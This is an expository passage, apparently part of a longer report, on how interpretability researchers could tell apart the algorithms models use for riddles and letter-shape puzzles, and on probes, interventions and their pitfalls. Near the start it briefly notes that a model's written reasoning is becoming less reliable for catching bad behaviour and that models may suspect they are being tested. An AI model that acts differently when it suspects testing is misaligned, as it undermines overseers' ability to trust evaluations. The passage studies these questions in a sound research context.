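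In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, first author of the study with the Dallas and rabbit experiments, described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating activations into text is going better.

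Most of the reasons Lindsey gives are about urgency. Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour. His team also has to investigate real incidents, which requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. These questions are narrower than asking what algorithm the model used. An investigator may only need to know whether a model suspected it was being tested, and can find that out without knowing how the model came to suspect it.

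So the changes are only partly evidence that full reverse-engineering is too hard. They also mean that fewer people at these two companies will work on questions like the one in this report, even if those questions have answers.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues for continuing to pursue full understanding. It compares the pragmatic approach to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer, and full understanding to using a debugger, which often reveals wrong assumptions immediately. It also argues that full understanding should be more useful for future models, because someone who knows why a method works is more likely to predict when it will fail.

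The author also thinks progress is measurable. In 2022, the published circuit for the "Mary and John" task had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and it didn't explain the feed-forward layers. OpenAI's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this in new models they trained to have few connections, so the results don't show how an existing model works. The author expects the technique can be extended to existing models, but admits that full understanding might not be possible. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised.

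One reply to the essay questions its goal, because models contain a huge amount of detail about the world and no person could hold all of it in mind. On this view, someone who settles for a partial explanation is doing much the same thing as the pragmatic researchers. The objection is weaker for a single riddle, since finding out why a model reinterpreted "Friday" doesn't require understanding everything the model has learned about horses.

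### Three meanings of "unknown"

Researchers may call the algorithm for riddles unknown simply because almost nobody has looked for it. Experiments on models' internals have mostly used rhymes, capital cities, multiple-choice questions and simple plots. Building an attribution graph of the cowboy riddle in an open model would be a fairly ordinary project, and it might show within weeks whether features for "horse" become active before the end of the question. Outside researchers can't do the same with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, because those models' weights are private.

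They may also mean that present tools can't find the algorithm. An attribution graph leaves out how the model chose its attention weights, and it explains only one token. A model may write thousands of tokens before it recognises the umbrella, so researchers would have to work out which tokens were important and then link their graphs. Better tools could solve these problems without any change to the models.

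The third possibility is that there is no single algorithm to find. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a much simpler task. The text introduces a technician who goes by "they", then a customer who goes by "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. It could recall the pronoun that came with the technician ("they"), repeat the latest pronoun ("she"), or follow a stereotype about technicians ("he").

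The researchers found signs of all three mechanisms in the models they examined. When they swapped the part of an activation that seemed to carry one of the mechanisms, the pronoun often changed as expected from that mechanism, though how often varied a lot between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off one attention head that repeated the latest pronoun raised accuracy from 46% to 90% on 50 test sentences. The model apparently already had the correct mechanism, but the one that repeated the latest pronoun often overrode it.

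A formula combining the three mechanisms matched the models' choices closely, scoring 0.915 to 0.995 out of 1. But the stereotype mechanism alone scored 0.87 to 0.99, and Trinley and colleagues note that some other single mechanism might explain the choices equally well. The swaps and the attention head are better evidence than these scores that several mechanisms compete.

Riddles could easily be like this. A model might have partly memorised the cowboy riddle, classify it as the kind that uses a word as a name, and associate "rides" with a horse. All three would make the same answer more likely, and changing a few words of the question could change which one mattered most. This could also vary between models, since models learned one of two algorithms for tracking shuffles, depending on chance.

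A reader of the OpenAI researcher's essay suggested, more generally, that there might be a correct explanation of a model's behavior on each small group of inputs but none that covers them all. For riddles, researchers would then need to know which mechanisms a model has and what determines which one it uses. Trinley and colleagues have begun to do this for three pronouns, but they knew in advance which pronoun each mechanism would produce. In the cowboy riddle, every mechanism might lead to the same answer, the horse, so the answer would not show which one the model used.

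## What experiments would tell the explanations apart?

The kind of test that worked for the shuffled cups is better suited to letter-shape puzzles, such as the umbrella, than to riddles, because the puzzles' instructions spell out most of the steps. Nobody has run the test proposed below.

### Lamps and wine glasses

A script would assemble each puzzle from a stock of letters, lines, turns and places to attach things. One puzzle might read:

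> Imagine a capital D. Turn it 90 degrees to the left. Attach a vertical line at the bottom centre. Put a short horizontal line under the vertical line. What does it look like?

The turned D is a dome, so with a stem and a base it looks like a table lamp. The twin of this puzzle changes one word so that the D turns to the right. Its curve now faces down, and the same stem and base make a wine glass.

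Other twins would use the same steps in a different order. If the solver turns a D to the right and then puts a small "o" on top, the figure looks like a scoop of ice cream in a bowl. If the solver puts the "o" on top first and then turns the whole figure to the right, the "o" ends up at the side, like the handle of a teacup.

The script would store coordinates, so it could draw the figure after every step and record, for example, which way the flat side faces. Researchers could use these records to train probes. People would name the finished drawings, and the researchers would keep only the figures to which most people give the same name. Finding these figures would probably be the slowest part, because most combinations of letters don't look like anything. With 400 usable pairs, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Each model would answer every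 puzzle twice, once immediately and once after reasoning in writing.

Researchers have already done most of these things with other tasks. Fascendini and colleagues paired riddles with altered versions, Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and Boppana and colleagues cut written reasoning short. Scripts can also generate much harder problems. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) rewrote olympiad mathematics problems as short programs for the competition described in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*. Changing the side lengths of a triangle in one of these programs gives a new problem and its answer.

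### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions for a model that uses only one method.

| Test | Retrieval | Parallel weighing | Composition | Written search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar wording, same figure | Less accurate | Less accurate if the new words have weaker associations | About as accurate | About as accurate, perhaps with more writing |
| Same steps, reordered so that the figure changes | Same object for both orders | Same object for both orders | Right object for each | Right object for each |
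| One changed clue (left to right) | The more familiar object both times | Usually the same object both times | Right object for each | Right object for each |
| Reading the turned shape before the model writes anything | Not readable | Not readable, though several objects may be | Readable | Not readable until the model writes it |
| Replacing the turned shape inside the model | No effect | Little effect | Lamp becomes wine glass | Little effect if the text already states the shape |
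| Removing the written reasoning | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect if the model has enough layers | Much less accurate |

Retrieval and parallel weighing predict the same results for reordered steps and for the changed clue. If a model answers "lamp" to both twin puzzles, it probably ignored the direction of the turn, but the answers don't show whether it recalled a lamp or added up associations. Unfamiliar wording separates the two explanations only weakly. Suppressing "lamp" inside the model would be a better test. If the model weighs candidates, another object that fits most of the clues, such as a mushroom, should replace the lamp, as "habit" replaced "rabbit". If the model retrieves a stored answer, it may have no second candidate.

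Composition and written search also predict the same results on those two tests. Removing the written reasoning separates them only if the model can fit all the steps of composition into one forward pass. If it can't, it may need the text just to record one shape after another, without searching. Researchers would then have to check whether the model writes down possible objects and rejects some of them.

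If removing the reasoning makes no difference, that is evidence against written search, but it doesn't distinguish between the other three explanations. The lamp puzzle is also a poor test of search because the solver only has to name the finished figure. Researchers would need another family of puzzles, perhaps cryptic clues generated by a script, to study how models find a hidden trick.

Supporters of structure matching would have to say in advance which texts the model is matching and what answers that leads to.

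### Swapping a dome for a bowl

Replacing the shape is the most informative test in the table, but it is easy to get wrong. Suppose researchers copy the activation at the end of the "turn" sentence from the wine-glass puzzle into the lamp puzzle, and the answer changes to "wine glass". They may have copied only the word "right", which the model could have used later without working out a shape.

A better source puzzle would produce the same bowl with different instructions: "Turn it upside down. Turn it 90 degrees to the left." Both puzzles then end with the same turn, but the D is a dome in one and a bowl in the other. If copying the activation at the final "left" into the other puzzle changes the answer, that activation must contain more than the latest instruction. The model can't have recognised a wine glass by that point, because attention doesn't reach the later sentences about the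 stem and base.

The activation might still contain "upside down" as an instruction that the model hasn't carried out yet. To check this, researchers could train a probe to read the direction of the flat side on puzzles with one turn, then test it on puzzles with two. A probe that had only learned to detect the word "right" would fail on the two-turn bowl puzzle, which never uses that word.

### Controls

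A probe has to predict the shape more accurately than someone could without the activations. For puzzles with one turn, a program that looks only for the words "left" and "right" would always identify the shape, so even a perfectly accurate probe would not show that the model had worked it out. Researchers should also try the probe on a network with random weights, and choose the best layer using different puzzles from the ones they report results on.

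Choosing a probe's layer on the same data used to test it can make a useless probe look good. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, found this problem in the AIMO organisers' baseline probe. Its reported accuracy was 58.4%, but the average over all layers was 50.1%, no better than guessing. Choosing the layer on separate data gave 55.2%.

Interventions can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) shows that a swap can change the answer exactly as a hypothesis predicts by linking two pieces of information that the model itself never connects. In the paper's example, a model writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. The activation also contains the subject's gender, which has nothing to do with the verb.

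Here is how the swap works with invented numbers. Let the first entry of an activation stand for gender (−1 for a man, 1 for a woman) and the second for number (negative for singular, positive for plural). "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so their activations are h = (−1, −0.5) and s = (1, −0.5). Researchers often use a program to search for the direction u along which a swap has the predicted effect. The swap replaces only the part of the activation that lies along u:

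new activation = h + u (u · (s − h))

Suppose the program chooses the diagonal, u = (1, 1)/√2. The difference s − h is (2, 0), so the swap adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 0.5). The second entry is now positive, and the model writes "are" after "the man". Someone who saw only this result might conclude that the model uses plural verbs for women.

Sutter and colleagues found a swap like this in Pythia (1 billion weights). They also found one for a much more believable hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) has a feature for carrying the one when it adds two-digit numbers. The swap changed the tens digit as predicted. But deleting the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model may have compensated for the loss, but the result suggests that it didn't need the supposed carry feature.

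Their search allowed slightly more flexible directions than researchers normally use. The usual search was much less successful at finding these false features, but they prove that it can also find them under stricter conditions.

In the lamp test, researchers could make the D red in half of the puzzles and blue in the rest, since colour doesn't affect whether the figure is a lamp. They would then run the same search for a colour feature that switches the answer from "lamp" to "wine glass". If the colour swap worked as well as the shape swap, the shape result would mean little. Deleting the shape feature should also harm the model's answers more than deleting an equally large random part of the activation.

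The twins also need to be about equally hard. If wine glasses are easier to recognise than lamps, a model could do better on one twin for a reason unrelated to the turn. Researchers could check how quickly people name the drawings and how long another model reasons about each puzzle. They should also vary which twin they treat as the original.

Ishraq and colleagues trained a probe to estimate a problem's difficulty by predicting how long a model would reason about it. On 34 labelled cases from the competition, answers to easier problems were more likely to survive changes, and the probe scored 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On another set of mathematics problems, the relation reversed and the score was 0.35. A signal that seems to detect sound reasoning may therefore only track how hard the problems in one collection are.

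They also tested whether the model uses this information. Pushing the activations of a small Qwen model along the difficulty direction changed the probe's readings in later layers, but not how long the model reasoned. They tried only one layer and one strength, so a larger push might have affected reasoning length.

### Removing documents from the training text

The tests so far can't show that a model needed particular training texts. To test that, researchers need a model with public training data, such as OLMo. They could search the data for the puzzle's wording, for other puzzles about turned letters, and for descriptions that connect a D with a lamp. Finding nothing close would make exact recall very unlikely, but finding a match wouldn't show whether the model had used it.

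To test whether related documents help a model solve the puzzles, researchers would have to train at least three models: one on all the text, one with the related documents removed, and one with the same number of random documents removed. If only the model trained without the related documents failed the puzzles, those documents probably mattered.

This would be expensive. Researchers usually estimate training computation as six operations per weight per token, so a model with 7 billion weights trained on 4 trillion tokens needs about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. A graphics processor that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 117,000 hours. Three models would take 350,000 hours and cost $700,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour, not counting repeat runs to allow for chance differences in training.

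Training a model with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens would take only about 420 hours, but the model probably couldn't solve the puzzles. Even the much larger open models that McCarty and Morales tested scored below the human average. Adding text would take less compute than removing it. Researchers could train one of two copies of a capable open model a little longer on documents about an invented type of puzzle. This would show what a model can learn from such documents, but not how the original model learned to solve the lamp puzzle.

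Removing training data also tests some kinds of retrieval better than others. Researchers can delete copies of a puzzle, and perhaps most puzzles of the same type, but they can't easily delete every text that would help a model match the structure of the lamp puzzle, because descriptions of letters, domes and lamps are so common. A model trained without those descriptions would probably be worse at many other things.

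Influence estimates would take less compute, and Štefánik and colleagues planned such a baseline to judge how far a model's answer depends on memorised text. But Sindlinger and colleagues found that these estimates can miss the documents that mattered.

### Predicting answers and errors in advance

A proposed algorithm should have to predict the model's answers, including the wrong ones, to puzzles nobody has given it yet. This standard is demanding, but different algorithms can pass weaker ones, as they did with the XOR network. Someone who adjusts an explanation after seeing the answers can also make it fit almost anything.

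Predicting correct answers isn't enough either. If a model solves 900 of 1,000 puzzles, someone who predicts that it will solve every puzzle will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything about the model. The 100 errors are more informative, as are the twins for which the explanations disagree. If the model works out each shape but often confuses left with right, it should answer "wine glass" to the lamp puzzle and make the same kind of mistake with other turned letters. If it is recalling the famous umbrella puzzle, it should answer "umbrella" to many puzzles that put something under a turned D.

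*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar argument about how a translation system handles gender. The system might use gender directly, or it might use a person's profession as a substitute. Both explanations hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, so researchers can only decide between them by testing the system on new data where the explanations predict different behaviour.

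Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried this with 270 small transformers that judged strings of brackets. In the training examples, a model could get every answer right by counting the opening and closing brackets or by checking that they nest properly. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on examples like these. The researchers then tested the models on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of both brackets but doesn't nest. Some models accepted these strings and others rejected them.

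The researchers could often use a model's attention on ordinary examples to predict which rule it would follow. Models with heads that tracked where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones usually followed the nesting rule. But when the researchers disabled the attention patterns, models with one type of these heads became better at following the rule, so the pattern had predicted the rule while making it harder to follow. Correct predictions can therefore come from a by-product of the algorithm, and researchers who want to know the algorithm's steps also need to intervene on the model.

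Li and colleagues accept this and argue that predicting behaviour is a worthwhile goal in itself. Their results also show a weakness of interventions. Disabling the attention patterns lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unusual ones. An intervention that has little effect on familiar puzzles may therefore have a large effect on unfamiliar ones.

Knowing a real mechanism can improve predictions for larger models. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) mainly studied Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. Earlier work had located where the model compares the price with each limit.

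To predict whether the model had answered a new question correctly, the researchers copied the results of these comparisons from it into questions the model already answered correctly. They then checked whether the answers to those questions changed as they should under the known mechanism. If they did, the model had probably used its usual method on the new question, and the researchers predicted that its answer was right.

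This approach was the best on 8 of 10 tests with altered questions. When the currency format changed, it scored 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing, while the model's own confidence scored 0.63. On ordinary questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it did no better than confidence (0.79 against 0.81). Huang and colleagues think this is because MMLU mixes many subjects, so researchers know only a small part of how the model answers. Researchers also currently know only a small part of how models solve riddles. The method also predicts only whether an answer is right, but an account of the algorithm should predict which wrong answer the model gives.

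### A competition in predicting failures

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, which opened in July 2026, applies a version of this standard to strong models. Entrants receive an olympiad problem and a model that solves it, and predict whether the model will still succeed when the problem changes. Some changes, such as new wording, renamed variables, typos or irrelevant details, don't affect the correct answer. Others make the problem impossible, which the model should detect. The organisers planned to use 150 problems for development and 30 unpublished ones for the final test.

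Štefánik and colleagues built two baselines and tried them on a DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. One baseline, a probe, reached 58%, and the other, which uses the model's confidence while reasoning, reached 69%. The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website lists a workshop on 11 December 2026.

The difficulty probe that Ishraq and colleagues entered was right on 10 of 14 hidden cases for small models and 14 of 21 for the main competition. Always giving the same prediction for a given model would have got 9 and 12 right. The probe did better on the 34 labelled cases, getting 28 right, but a method that used only the length of the problem got 24.

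Their analysis also raises doubts about what the competition measures. When two of the open models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed in all 20 pairs, so they may depend more on the problem than on how each model reasons. Adding a statement that contradicted the problem caused failure more often than any other change, although this estimate comes from only seven problems. In a separate test with contradictory problems, the small model Skywork never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts and gave the original answer in 44% of them.

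That is similar to answering "the horse" to the cowboy riddle after someone has removed its trick. An entrant could do well by predicting which problems lead models to overlook a contradiction, without learning how the models solve the original.

### When none of the candidates fits

The table of predictions is only useful if it includes the right explanation. The graph-search experiment by Eberle and colleagues shows what can happen when the list of explanations is too short. The experiment is part of their proposal for AlgEval, a research programme to identify the basic operations that models use and how those operations combine.

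Under the proposal, researchers would build a library of basic operations, such as copying a token, and a set of simple tasks that require them. They would record the mechanisms that carry out each operation and study how the operations combine into larger algorithms. They would also disable parts of the model to test whether those parts do what the researchers think. They would add each new operation to the library for later studies.

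In their example, Eberle and colleagues gave two Llama 3.1 models a description of connected rooms and asked whether a path led from the lobby to a particular room. A model could answer this with breadth-first search, which explores all the rooms one step away before going further, or depth-first search, which follows one route to its end before trying another. They assumed that each layer might carry out one step of a search, and took the two rooms with the most similar activations in each layer as that layer's step. They then compared the resulting sequence with every order of steps the two searches could produce.

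On average, breadth-first search matched only 18% of the steps and depth-first search only 24%. In the 8-billion-weight model, attention from the last token favoured the correct path in 14 of 32 layers and the wrong path in only three. Eberle and colleagues suggest that the model gradually directs attention towards the goal instead of searching every route. The 70-billion-weight model gave similar results.

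This is weak evidence against search, because a model could take several steps in one layer, or use several layers for one step. A random order of rooms would also match some of the steps. The failure to match is still useful, because if the researchers had compared only the two searches, they might have reported that the model uses depth-first search, which fitted slightly better. In the lamp test too, researchers should reject all the explanations if every one predicts the model's errors badly.

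### Do two models solve it the same way?

If researchers worked out how one open model solves the lamp puzzle, they would still need to find out whether the explanation applies to other models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, March 2026) describes a way to test this without first specifying the explanation.

They take model A and change parts that don't matter for the task, which gives a variant that should still use the same algorithm. Then they compare activations. If A's activations are usually closer to those of its own variant than to those of model B, A and B probably work differently. They make the same comparison starting from B, and repeat both for n rounds. If s is the number of times a model was closer to its own variant, the score is

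1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two models are indistinguishable, each is closer to its own variant about half the time. Each round has two comparisons, so s is about n and the score is close to 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first used models with known algorithms. They built six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count the numbers. Pairs of models that used the same program had high scores. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, but pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01, so the score also reflected how similar the algorithms were.

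They then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on the "Mary and John" task. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, while the average between them was 0.13. This fits the earlier studies, but models in the same family also share training data, which could itself make their activations similar.

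Outside researchers could use the method only on open models. They would also need to know which parts of a model don't matter for the lamp puzzle, which nobody has worked out yet.

### What would a mixture look like?

Suppose replacing the dome with a bowl changes "lamp" to "wine glass" in half the trials. The model might use composition on some puzzles and retrieval on others, or it might use both on every puzzle, with the two supporting different answers.

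Distinguishing these cases requires the results for individual puzzles, not just the average. If the model uses one method per puzzle, the swap should raise the probability of the new object to nearly 100% in some puzzles and leave it near zero in the rest. If both methods are active in each puzzle, as they seemed to be in the Dallas question, the probability should rise only partway in many puzzles.

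If several tests sorted the puzzles the same way, that would be strong evidence that the model uses different methods on different puzzles. On puzzles where the swap works, a probe should be able to read the turned shape, the model should answer the twins differently, and deleting the shape feature should lower accuracy. Deleting it should not affect the other puzzles, but unfamiliar wording should lower accuracy more on those.

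In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tried sorting problems by method on a smaller scale. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and to evaluate short logical expressions. For addition, the candidate methods included starting with the first two numbers or with the last two. In the middle layers, no single description of what the model had added so far fitted every problem.

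They then assigned different problems to different descriptions. In the logic task, which has only 64 possible problems, no single description perfectly explained the interventions on more than half of the problems, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When the researchers accepted descriptions that were right only 80% of the time, combining them no longer helped, because a single description already covered every problem.

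Part of the improvement was inevitable, because the procedure gives each description the problems it explains best, and so a combination always covers at least as many problems as its best member. With enough methods to choose from, researchers could explain any model this way. So they should sort one set of puzzles, find a rule for which method the model uses, and write down what that rule predicts for a new set before running the model on it.
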